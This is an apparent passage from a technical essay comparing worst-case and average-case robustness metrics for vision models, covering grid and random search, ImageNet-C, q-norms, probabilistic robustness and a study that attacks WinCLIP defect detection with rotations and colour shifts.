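Shifting an image can push part of the object out of view, which could itself cause errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search with a black border around each image, wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and with networks trained on such images. The ImageNet network's accuracy still fell from 73.60% on unaltered images to 15.38% under grid search, so cropping does not explain the failures.

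They also tried to make networks more robust. Training on randomly rotated and shifted photographs only raised ImageNet accuracy under grid search from 31.42% to 32.90%. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each photograph raised it to 52.76%. When the network also took a majority vote over several random versions of each test image, accuracy reached 56%. The same combination reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST.

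A model trained against one search method needs to be tested with another. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by gradient ascent. Its accuracy was 91.83% on unaltered images and 89.87% when gradient ascent chose the test perturbations, but only 69.74% when grid search chose them.

### Is a grid of 775 points fine enough?

Yang and colleagues checked this by repeating some of their tests with 10 values for each shift and 75 angles, or 7,500 versions of each image. The repeated tests covered three training methods on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the smallest and largest fall in accuracy on each dataset.

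| Dataset | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.17% to 91.79% | 88.83% to 88.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.89% to 74.58% | 68.14% to 65.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.30% to 47.95% | 35.93% to 33.62% |

Nearly ten times as many runs lowered accuracy by about 0.4 to 2.5 points, a small correction compared with the gap between worst-of-10 and grid search. However, the check included only networks trained on worst-case rotations and shifts. Standard networks may well have more failures between grid points.

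The finer grid may also have missed failures that the coarser one found. For example, five evenly spaced shifts from −3 to 3 pixels include zero, but ten do not. Halving the spacing gives a cleaner check, because the new grid contains every point in the old one and the score therefore can't rise. This turns a 5 by 5 by 31 grid into one of 9 by 9 by 61, or 4,941 points. A small fall in the score suggests but doesn't prove that little remains to be found. To rule out failures between grid points, the evaluator needs a proven limit on how much the model's output can change from one point to the next.

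### How quickly random draws find failures

For worst-of-k, the expected error is easy to calculate. Let $p_i$ be the failure rate of image $i$, the probability that the model gets it wrong under one random perturbation. The image survives one draw with probability $1 - p_i$, and it survives k independent draws with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. The expected score is the mean of these survival probabilities:

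$$\mathbb{E}[A_k] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-p_i)^k.$$

For k = 1 this is the average-case score. As k grows, each image with a positive failure rate contributes less, and in the limit only images with a failure rate of zero contribute. That limit is the true worst-case score, except that random draws miss failures that have zero probability of being drawn, such as one that occurs only at a single exact angle.

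The approach to the limit is slow when failures are rare.

| Failure rate of the image | Missed by 10 draws | Missed by 100 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost never | 5 |
| 10% | 34.9% | almost never | 29 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 2,995 |

For small failure rates, the last column is roughly 3 divided by the rate. The same calculation bounds an image's failure rate when the search finds no failures. After ten draws without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 26%. After 775, the limit is 0.39%.

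When a random search misses failures, the measured score is higher than the true worst-case score. Suppose the model never fails on 60% of the images, fails on half the perturbations for another 20%, and fails on 1% of the perturbations for the remaining 20%. The average-case score is 89.8%. Worst-of-10 gives 78.1% on average, worst-of-100 gives 67.3%, and the true worst-case score is 60%. With ten draws, the search finds a failure on nearly every image in the second group but on few in the third.

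In the ImageNet results, failure rates must differ greatly between photographs, with many at or close to zero. Accuracy under one random perturbation was 63.39%, so if every photograph had the same failure rate, it would be 36.6%. By the formula, worst-of-10 accuracy would then be $0.6339^{10}$, or about 1%, but the actual figure was 47.83%.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, but it usually affects the failure rates. If a failure requires each parameter to lie in a particular fifth of its range, the failure rate is 0.8% with three parameters and 0.0064% with six. A 95% chance of finding a failure then takes about 46,800 draws instead of 373. Barbany Mayor's results with six parameters show how much a search with a small k can miss. An MNIST network trained on the worst of ten random versions was 75.91% accurate under worst-of-10 and 39.58% under worst-of-100, and there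 is no evidence that accuracy would have stopped falling there.

In Barbany Mayor's tests with three parameters, an evolution strategy, which learns from its results as it searches, did no better than worst-of-10 with the same budget. A standard MNIST network was 27.19% accurate under worst-of-10, 37.61% under ten rounds of the evolution strategy and 37.87% under a hundred. Grid search reduced its accuracy to zero. Barbany Mayor's explanation is that the most harmful perturbations tend to lie near the edges of the permitted range, which the evolution strategy seldom reaches because it samples from a normal distribution around the current perturbation.

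### Searching over lights and objects

Recent work uses black-box search to change the scene in front of the camera instead of the finished image. Much of it tests vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. Each trial is a full attempt at a task in a simulator, during which the model runs many times. The test scenes come from *LIBERO*, a widely used collection of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies them within ranges fixed in advance, for example by moving the camera up to twice as far away or turning it by 2 to 10 degrees. A search instead concentrates on the settings that do the most harm.

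*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searched separately over the rotation of objects, the position and strength of a light, and the position of a printed picture on the table. It used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws a batch of settings, keeps the most harmful, and uses them to shift and reshape the distribution for the next batch. Each search tries up to 500 settings, with 10 in each of 50 rounds. One model, π0.5, failed on 4.0% of tasks in ordinary scenes, 35.0% with random object rotations, and 86.0% with the rotations the search found. Lighting had a much smaller effect, with 5.0% failures under random lights and 12.0% after the search.

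In one group of tasks, π0.5's failure rate under object rotation rose from 18% at the start of the search to 93% after 40 rounds and 98% at the end, so stopping early would have made the model look far more reliable. Harmful settings took up little of the range, since the failure rate fell back to 18% when Liu, Ruan and colleagues made the final distribution ten times as wide.

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, searched for the most harmful spotlight by varying the lamp's height, beam angle, intensity and three components of its colour. They used a form of Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. The first 50 of the 300 trials used random settings. Each search took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the tasks.

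The spotlight stayed the same for every attempt, so the result is a uniform worst-case score. A per-sample score would need a separate search for each of the 500 attempts in a group of tasks. At 300 trials per search, that would take 150,000 attempts. If the search missed the worst spotlight, the reported score is higher than the true uniform worst case.

Missing the worst perturbation would make no difference to the standard model's score. In one group of tasks, the model succeeded 81.2% of the time under ordinary light, 15.4% under random spotlights and 0% under the spotlight that the search picked. Even a complete search couldn't have found a score lower than 0%.

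Watanabe and colleagues trained a second model on images with strong random changes of colour and brightness. In two of the three groups of tasks, it did slightly better under the optimized spotlight than under random ones, with success rates of 78.8% against 77.4% and 93.2% against 91.6%. With 500 attempts per figure, differences of this size could easily be chance. If they are real, the search missed worse spotlights, because the worst single setting can't be better for the model than the average setting. There may also have been few harmful spotlights to find. The model did about as well on grey images as on coloured ones, which suggests that it had learned to ignore colour, in which case coloured light would do it little harm.

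Both studies compare the worst setting an optimizer found in hundreds of trials with random settings that were not selected for harm. The gap therefore reflects both the number of settings tried and how the optimizer chose them. Separating these effects would require giving random search the same number of trials and keeping its worst setting too. Plain random draws did well in Barbany Mayor's tests, so this comparison would be worth running.

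### Telling a robust model from a weak search

A high score can mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. In research on pixel changes, the reason has often been a poor search. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attack methods. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they obtained lower accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. The earlier scores were too high partly because the attacks were badly tuned, and partly because some defences made the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors.

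Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for avoiding such mistakes in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises its advice as adapting the attack to the model, using several kinds of attack, and checking that each attack has converged, meaning that more steps no longer change the result.

Convergence is necessary but proves little by itself. *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) compared four black-box methods by how small a pixel change they needed to fool a model. Two had stopped improving after 3,000 runs per image, but one still needed much larger changes than the other (it was designed for a different measure of size). Random search can also level off before it finds the worst case. Suppose a model never fails on 40% of the images, fails half the time on another 40%, and fails once in 10,000 draws on the remaining 20%. The worst-of-10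 score is 60.0% and the worst-of-100 score is 59.8%, which looks like convergence, but the true worst-case score is 40%.

Evaluators often cut the search short to save compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports tests on a random quarter of the test images, with 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. Using a quarter of the images makes the confidence interval about twice as wide but doesn't bias the score. Reducing the number of steps can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. The paper justifies the reduction on the grounds that vulnerable images usually fail early and extra steps add little for the rest. This is reasonable if someone has checked it on the models being evaluated, for instance by running all 100 steps on some of the images that survived 40.

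For plain accuracy, the search can stop at an image's first error, so a better way to save runs is to start with a quick method and use the slower one only on images the model still classifies correctly. Maho and colleagues describe a benchmark, RobustBench, that works this way. For the standard ImageNet network, worst-of-10 leaves 47.83% of the photographs correctly classified, so following it with the grid on those alone would take about 381 runs per photograph on average instead of 775, and the score would be no higher than with the grid alone.

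An evaluator can estimate how many failures a quick search misses by running a much more thorough search on a random sample of the images where the quick search found none. Suppose the quick search finds no failure on 600 of 1,000 images, and the evaluator samples 100 of those 600. If the model fails on 4 of the 100, running the thorough search on all 600 would lower the score from 60% to about 57.6%. This estimate doesn't include failures that both searches miss.

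Scores from different papers are comparable only if the searches were similar. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticizes tests of attack methods for differing in their models, the correctness of their code and their computing budgets. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which concerns attacks on text models, recommends publishing failed attacks with the search procedure and not treating them as evidence of robustness against every permitted change. Anyone can confirm a successful attack without knowing the search procedure by running the model on the altered input. A similar report for a vision model would give the parameter ranges, search method and number of runs per image with the score, for example "31.42% under a grid of 775 rotations and shifts" instead of "31.42% worst-case accuracy".

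## How does it differ from average-case robustness?

The average-case score depends on how often a model fails across all images and perturbations, while the per-sample worst-case score depends on how many images it fails on under at least one perturbation. Two models can therefore have the same average-case score but differ by 90 points on the worst-case score.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

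The standard example of average-case measurement is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation photographs, which gives 75 altered versions of each photograph. The details of a corruption vary between photographs (each gets its own fog cloud, for example), and networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions before being tested on ImageNet-C.

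Some corruptions are much harder than others, since fog often hides an object and a change in brightness seldom does. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

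The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually multiplied by 100. If a model's error rates at the five levels of fog add up to 150% and AlexNet's add up to 375%, the model's corruption error for fog is 40. This means that it makes 40% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 40% of foggy photographs wrong. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. SqueezeNet, a small network, scored 104.4 even though it was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on unaltered photographs.

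A model can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on unaltered photographs before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

In the original tests, ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, but relative mCE had hardly improved between AlexNet and the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced AlexNet's.

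Newer models have much lower scores. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for the model of that name, which learned from images without human labels, and scores of 22.7, 24.1 and 30.0 for three other large models, PEcore, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. The comparison with 76.7 is rough, because the newer tests trained a simple classifier on top of each model and used images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, larger than those the early networks took. Higher accuracy on clean photographs still doesn't guarantee a lower mCE, since SigLIP 2 was more accurate than DINOv2 on clean photographs (89.1% against 87.3%) but worse under corruption.

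### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A fails on every version of 10% of the images and never fails on the rest, while model B fails on 10% of the versions of every image.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case score | 90% | 90% |
| Uniform worst-case score, failures spread evenly over the perturbations | 90% | 90% |
| Uniform worst-case score, model B failing on the same perturbations for every image | 90% | 0% |
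| Per-sample worst-case score | 90% | 0% |

The average doesn't distinguish the two because it adds up failures regardless of which images they fall on. The uniform score distinguishes them only if B's failures coincide.

An average does put some limits on the per-sample score. Let each image have $k$ equally weighted versions, and let $e$ be the average error rate. There are then $ke$ failures per image on average. If they all pile up on a few images, as with model A, only a share $e$ of the images is affected. If they spread out as thinly as possible, up to $ke$ of the images have at least one. The per-sample worst-case score therefore satisfies

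$$\max(0,\, 1 - ke) \;\le\; A_{\text{ps}} \;\le\; 1 - e.$$

A model with an average error of 1% across the 75 versions of each image in ImageNet-C could have a per-sample worst-case score anywhere from 25% to 99%. The exact score can be calculated from the existing results for each image, but not from their average.

Even the uniform score can reverse a ranking. Saxena and colleagues compared nine vision-language models on the question set MMBench. After they adjusted for how much each model relied on the picture, Molmo2-8B had the third-lowest average loss. It also had the largest drop under its worst single setting, 33.9 points. Undoing the adjustment gives Molmo2-8B an average-case score of about 86.3%, against 82.8% for InternVL3.5-4B, but a uniform worst-case score of 54.5%, against 55.8%. With 869 questions, the 1.3-point difference could be chance, but Molmo2-8B's 3.5-point average-case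 lead disappears either way.

### One encounter or many

The per-sample worst-case score is easy to interpret when a system encounters the same items repeatedly. For example, a fleet of cars may pass the same road signs at noon, at dusk and in the rain. If the cars eventually see each sign under every permitted condition, the score is the share of signs that they never misread.

Worst-case accuracy becomes more relevant as the number of encounters grows. If conditions vary independently from one encounter to the next, the share of items with no error after $n$ encounters follows the worst-of-k formula, with encounters in place of random draws. This share stays at 90% for model A, but for model B it falls to 34.9% after 10 encounters and 0.5% after 50.

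With 1,000 items and 50 encounters each, A and B both make about 5,000 errors. A makes them on 100 items, 50 times each, and B makes about five on every item. If one misread sign is enough to cause a crash, or one false rejection is enough to lock a customer out permanently, the number of items with at least one error is what matters, and B is far worse. If each error does the same small amount of harm, the two are equally good and the average is the right score.

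The average is also the right score when a system sees each item once and the evaluator knows how often each condition occurs. For example, a sorting machine that photographs each hazelnut once, under lamps whose variation the factory has recorded, will make errors at the average-case rate. The per-sample score is still a lower bound in this case if the other conditions for one hold, but it may be far too low to be useful for planning.

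A model with a lower per-sample score can be easier to fix. Suppose the system takes five photographs of each item under independently varying conditions and uses the majority prediction. Model B then errs only if it misclassifies at least three of the five photographs, which happens 0.9% of the time, so its accuracy rises to 99.1%. Model A stays at 90%, because extra photographs don't help with items it never recognises. Someone choosing between them on the per-sample score alone would pick A and give up nine points of accuracy.

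### Why the gap grows with dimension

For small changes to individual pixels, random and worst-case perturbations are almost unrelated. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which computes $w \cdot x + b$ from an image $x$ and chooses between two classes by its sign. Suppose it classifies $x$ correctly, and $x$ lies a distance $m$ from the boundary between the classes.

1. The shortest perturbation that causes an error goes straight to the boundary, along the direction of $w$. Its length is $m$ (or a hair more, to get across).
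2. A random perturbation of length $r$ can be written as $r u$, where $u$ is a random direction, a vector of length 1. Only its component along $w$ changes the output. The rest runs parallel to the boundary.
3. In $d$ dimensions, the squares of the $d$ components of $u$ add up to 1. No direction is special, so each square has an expected value of $1/d$, and a typical component has size $1/\sqrt{d}$.
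4. The random perturbation therefore moves the image only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ towards the boundary, or away from it. To cover the distance $m$, it needs a length of about

$$r \approx m\sqrt{d}.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ numbers. A random perturbation has to be about $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$ times as long as the worst one to have a fair chance of causing an error.

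With three parameters, the square root is only 1.7. In three dimensions, the component of a random direction along $w$ is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 1, so the exact probabilities are easy to calculate. The table uses the normal approximation for 150,528 dimensions.

| Length of the random perturbation, as a multiple of the worst one | Chance of an error, d = 3 | Chance of an error, d = 150,528 |
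|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | practically zero |
| 10 | 45% | practically zero |
| 100 | 49.5% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 388 | 49.9% | 15.9% |

(The chance never exceeds 50%, because half of all random directions lead away from the boundary.)

Neural networks aren't linear, but they respond to pixel changes in much the same way. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 16 steps out of 255. For images it classified correctly when unaltered, the network also classified 97.21% of randomly perturbed versions correctly. When the attack suite AutoAttack chose the perturbations, the network classified none of these images correctly.

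Rotations, shifts and changes of hue are different because each has only one or two parameters, so harmful settings take up enough of the range for random draws to hit some of them. The linear calculation is only a guide here, since the loss can still have many separate peaks. Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network was 63% accurate under random rotations and shifts and 31% under the grid search, a large gap but much smaller than the one between 97% and zero.

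*Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair et al., 2021) measured the loss of CIFAR-10 networks with standard training under two sets of perturbations. One set allowed small changes to every pixel, and the other had five parameters: a mirror flip, rotation by up to 10 degrees, scaling by up to 10%, and cropping in two directions. The average loss was nearly the same, 0.453 for the pixel changes and 0.450 for the spatial ones, so an average-case test would have rated the two sets as about equally harmful. The worst loss found was 18.1 for the pixel changes and 5.6 for the spatial ones.

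How useful the worst-case score is as a bound depends on which perturbations it covers. Worst-case accuracy over all small pixel changes is a true lower bound on accuracy under random noise, but it is too far below that accuracy to be informative. When only a few physical parameters vary, the bound can be close enough to performance in deployment to be worth computing.

### Raising the loss to a power

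Rice and colleagues argue that most people want something between the two extremes. Worst-case scores may overrate harmful regions so small that random conditions never reach them, while averages may underrate regions that are small but not negligible. Their measure is the q-norm of the loss over the perturbations:

$$\|\mathcal{L}\|_{P,q} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{t \sim P}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(t(x)), y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

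The evaluator computes this measure for each image and averages the results. With $q = 1$, the measure is the average loss over perturbations drawn from $P$. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the perturbations with the highest losses. As $q$ goes to infinity, the measure approaches the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is continuous and $P$ covers the whole perturbation set.

For example, let the loss on an image be 0.1 under 99% of the perturbations and 5 under the other 1%. The q-norm is 0.15 for $q = 1$, 0.51 for $q = 2$, 3.15 for $q = 10$ and 4.77 for $q = 100$. The rare failures add only about 0.05 to the average, but they dominate the norm at $q = 10$.

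A q-norm also works where no worst case exists. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so some perturbation in its range will always ruin the picture completely. A worst-case score over the whole range is therefore meaningless, but a q-norm is still finite and useful if the loss doesn't grow too fast.

Estimating it is harder than estimating an average, because for large $q$ the result depends on high losses that random draws seldom find. Rice and colleagues start with ordinary random perturbations, then draw from distributions that increasingly favour high losses, with weights proportional to the loss raised to a power $t$ that rises from 0 to $q$. The estimate is the geometric mean of the sampled perturbations' losses. For the standard CIFAR-10 network under pixel changes, this method gave 4.99 at $q = 1000$, while 500 plain random draws gave 1.22. With five spatial parameters, the two methods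 were much closer, at 4.89 and 3.87, which fits the argument about dimension.

The choice of $q$ changes which network looks best. The table gives losses (lower is better) on CIFAR-10 under pixel changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1000 | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
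| Worst-case perturbations | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained on worst-case perturbations ranks last of the three on average, second at $q = 10$, and first from $q = 100$ on. Its loss is nearly the same under almost every perturbation, so it resembles model A in making its errors on particular images, however they are perturbed.

The q-norm's weakness is that $q$ has no plain meaning. An engineer can say that a camera tilts by up to 30 degrees but has no similar way to tell whether a factory needs $q = 10$ or $q = 100$.

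### Ignoring a small share of perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, make the same complaint about the q-norm and propose a parameter that is easier to interpret. An image counts as a success if the model is right on all but a small share $\rho$ of the perturbations. Their measure, here averaged over the test set, is

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\Pr_{t \sim P}\big(f(t(x_i)) = y_i\big) \ge 1 - \rho\Big].$$

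With $\rho = 1\%$, an image passes if its failure rate is at most 1%. With $\rho = 0$, the measure is the per-sample worst-case score, except that it ignores failures with zero probability. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training lowers accuracy on ordinary images mostly because of a few rare perturbations, and that a model that doesn't have to withstand them can stay more accurate.

Model A scores 90% for every $\rho$ below 1. Model B scores 0% for every $\rho$ below 10% and 100% from there on. A single value of $\rho$ can therefore make B look useless or perfect, and it's better to plot the whole curve. The curve also contains both of the familiar scores. Its left end is the worst-case score, and the area under it is the average-case score,

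$$\int_0^1 \text{ProbAcc}(\rho)\, d\rho = A_{\text{avg}},$$

because an image with failure rate $p$ passes for every $\rho$ from $p$ to 1 and so contributes $1 - p$. An evaluator who runs the full grid on every image, without stopping at the first error, gets the curve for that grid at no extra cost.

Small values of $\rho$ require many random draws. For example, an image with a failure rate of 3% should fail at $\rho = 1\%$, but in 100 draws the model will make at most one error about 19% of the time, and the image will pass by chance.

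Robey and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The last column gives accuracy when a gradient attack chose the perturbations.

| Training | Unaltered images | ProbAcc(1%) | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Worst-case perturbations (PGD) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

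Their method trains on the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of random perturbations. It ranks first on probabilistic accuracy but last on accuracy under attack. At least 87.8% of the test images pass at $\rho = 1\%$ even though some perturbation within range makes the model fail. That may be acceptable for a camera with random sensor noise, but if someone is choosing the perturbations, a probabilistic accuracy of 88.55% does not mean the model is protected.

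Robey and colleagues also prove a result about the input dimension $d$ for two normally distributed classes, allowing every perturbation up to a length $\varepsilon$. If a linear classifier only has to withstand a share $1 - \rho$ of the perturbations, its best possible error rate exceeds the best rate on unaltered inputs by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. This gap doesn't shrink if the classifier has to withstand all of them. They present the result as good news because, when $d$ is large, a classifier can withstand most perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy.

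The theorem can also be read less favorably, because in its setting, ignoring the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations is equivalent to shortening the permitted length from $\varepsilon$ to $v_\rho$. For $\rho = 1\%$ and 150,528 dimensions, $v_\rho$ is about 0.6% of $\varepsilon$, so the penalty for requiring robustness is small because almost none of the requirement remains. In three dimensions, $v_\rho$ is about 88% of $\varepsilon$, so leaving out 1% of rotations and shifts changes little. Probabilistic robustness therefore relaxes the worst-case requirement slightly for a few physical parameters but drastically for pixels.

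### Where does the distribution come from?

The average and both intermediate measures require a distribution $P$ over the perturbations, whereas a worst-case score requires only the perturbation set. The need for $P$ is a serious objection to those measures, because evaluators often know the range over which a condition can vary but not how often each value occurs.

The choice of distribution can decide whether an image passes. Suppose a model misreads a label only when the camera tilts by more than 25 degrees, out of a permitted 30. If all angles are equally likely, the failure rate is 16.7%. If tilts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, cut off at 30, the rate is 1.0%. With a threshold of $\rho = 5\%$, the image fails under the uniform distribution but passes under the bell curve.

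Wang and colleagues respond by taking the minimum over a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions. For each image they define

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \Pr_{t \sim P}\big(f(t(x)) = y\big)$$

and then average over the images. They prove that the result lies between the worst-case score and the average-case score for any distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution, the result equals the worst-case score, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the most harmful perturbation.

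In practice they use mixtures of bell curves, and a small neural network adjusts the curves' positions and widths to make the model fail as often as possible. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, counting for each model only the images it classified correctly when unaltered.

| Network | Uniform noise | Learned distribution | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
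| WideResNet-50 | 96.25% | 81.32% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.94% | 86.84% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | 93.36% | 74.53% | 0.00% |

ResNet-18 ranks first under uniform noise but third under the learned distribution. Gaussian and Laplace noise, two other standard choices, give the same ranking as uniform noise. Part of the change in ranking comes from the search. When Wang and colleagues guided the search against ResNet-50 with ResNet-18's internal features instead of ResNet-50's own, ResNet-50's score fell from about 87% to 80.12%, though it still ranked first by a much smaller margin.

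The learned scores are also too high to be minimums. Distributions that depend on both the image and its label include those that depend only on the label, so the minimum score over the larger set can't be higher. In tests on ResNet-18, the search reached 76.27% using both and 64.88% using only the label, so the first figure is at least 11 points above the true minimum. Like a worst-case search, a search for the worst distribution gives an upper bound on the minimum score.

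I doubt that the method removes the original objection, either.

The evaluator no longer has to choose a single distribution, but still has to specify which distributions are possible. Here, those are the distributions that a mixture of seven bell curves can represent, and they are not based on measurements of real cameras.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and concluded that training on worst-case perturbations usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. The ranking of methods depends on which images are counted. *PRBench* scores exclude unaltered images that the model misclassifies, whereas Robey and colleagues count every test image. Multiplying a *PRBench* score by the model's accuracy on unaltered images gives the approximate share of all images that pass. The figures are for a ResNet-18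 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 and $\rho = 1\%$.

| Training | Unaltered images | Pass, among images correct when unaltered | Pass, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Random uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Worst-case perturbations (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

Worst-case training drops from first to last of these four. Zhang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a model that is "robustly wrong" about an image isn't robust in any meaningful sense. But Robey and colleagues' formula compares the output with the correct label, so an image that the model always gets wrong already counts as a failure. Leaving such images out makes sense for studying how stable a model's right answers are, but an estimate of how many items a system will handle reliably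 has to include every image, as the per-sample worst-case score does.

Stronger noise restores the advantage of worst-case training. At four times the noise level, the average-case scores over all images are about 45% for standard training, 66% for training on random noise and 80% for training on worst-case perturbations.

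## What did the method show on CLIP-based defect detection?

Stangl and colleagues tested WinCLIP, a method that marks defects in product photographs without training on the product. They searched for rotations and colour shifts that lowered its scores. With WinCLIP's usual image model, the pixel-level area under the ROC curve (pixel AUROC) fell from 80.1% to 59.8% on one dataset and from 76.4% to 40.3% on another. The search found actual changes that cause these drops, so scores this low are possible. But pixel AUROC is calculated over the pixels of all images together, so even a complete search of each image would not guarantee that the score could fall no further.

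### How WinCLIP marks defects

Most defect detectors learn from many photographs of one product in good condition, so a factory needs a separate detector for each product. *WinCLIP* (Jeong, Zou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this training by using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP turns images and text into vectors, or lists of numbers, and was trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. WinCLIP uses these vectors to detect defects in four steps.

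1. Combine state words such as "flawless" and "damaged" with sentence templates to get many descriptions of a sound product and many of a defective one. Average the text vectors in each group.
2. Slide small windows across the photograph, 32 by 32 and 48 by 48 pixels in size, and compute CLIP's vector for each window.
3. Give each window a score from 0 to 1, which is higher the closer its vector is to the "defective" average compared with the "sound" one.
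4. Give each pixel the harmonic mean of the scores of all windows that contain it, then combine the two window sizes and a score for the whole image in the same way.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest value. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18, so one window that looks defect-free is enough to pull a pixel's score down.

The result is a map with a defect score for every pixel. The method is called zero-shot because it is given the product's name but no photographs of the product before the test.

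Three metrics compare the map with the defects that people have outlined. Pixel AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defect pixel has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound pixel, so guessing gives 50%. AUPRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, measures how much of each defect the map covers across a range of false-alarm rates. It weights all defects equally, so a small scratch counts as much as a large crack. F1-max combines the share of flagged pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the map flags, at the threshold that gives the best result.

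### The three changes

Stangl and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, any hue shift, and saturation shifts of up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose these limits so that a person could still see the defect clearly.

A rotated photograph no longer lines up with the outlines, so WinCLIP's map was rotated back by the same angle before scoring. Colour shifts don't move anything, so they need no such correction.

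Rotating the photograph and rotating the map both leave empty corners. Stangl and colleagues filled each missing pixel in the photograph with a copy of the nearest one. They filled the map's corners with zeros, the score for a perfectly sound pixel. The corners usually show only background, so these zeros are correct whatever the model predicts, and on difficult images almost any rotation can raise measured performance slightly. This explains a small peak near zero degrees in the worst angles the search found. The other worst angles were spread roughly evenly over the range.

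Copying edge pixels works only if the object doesn't reach the edge of the photograph, since a cut-off cable or smeared wood grain could look like a defect. To find suitable objects, Stangl and colleagues rotated the images by 45 degrees and measured how much the filled corners differed from the original ones. They then set a threshold by hand and inspected the remaining objects.

They used six of MVTec's 15 kinds of objects and surfaces (metal nut, pill, hazelnut, bottle, screw and capsule) and ten of VisA's 12 kinds of objects, leaving out candles and one set of capsules. The cut-off for corner error differed between the datasets, since VisA's cashews stayed in with an error of 0.049 while MVTec's cables were left out with 0.028. The results therefore cover separate objects on plain backgrounds, not textures such as carpet, leather or tile.

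### The loss and the search

With $z_i$ for the score of pixel $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a defect pixel and 0 for a sound one, the loss for one image is

$$\ell = \frac{\sum_i z_i (1-y_i)}{\sum_i (1-y_i) + \epsilon} - \frac{\sum_i z_i y_i}{\sum_i y_i + \epsilon}.$$

The loss is the average score of the sound pixels minus that of the defect pixels. If those averages are 0.2 and 0.6, the loss is −0.4. If a hue change moves them to 0.3 and 0.5, the loss rises to −0.2. The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero for photographs without a defect, where the loss is the average score.

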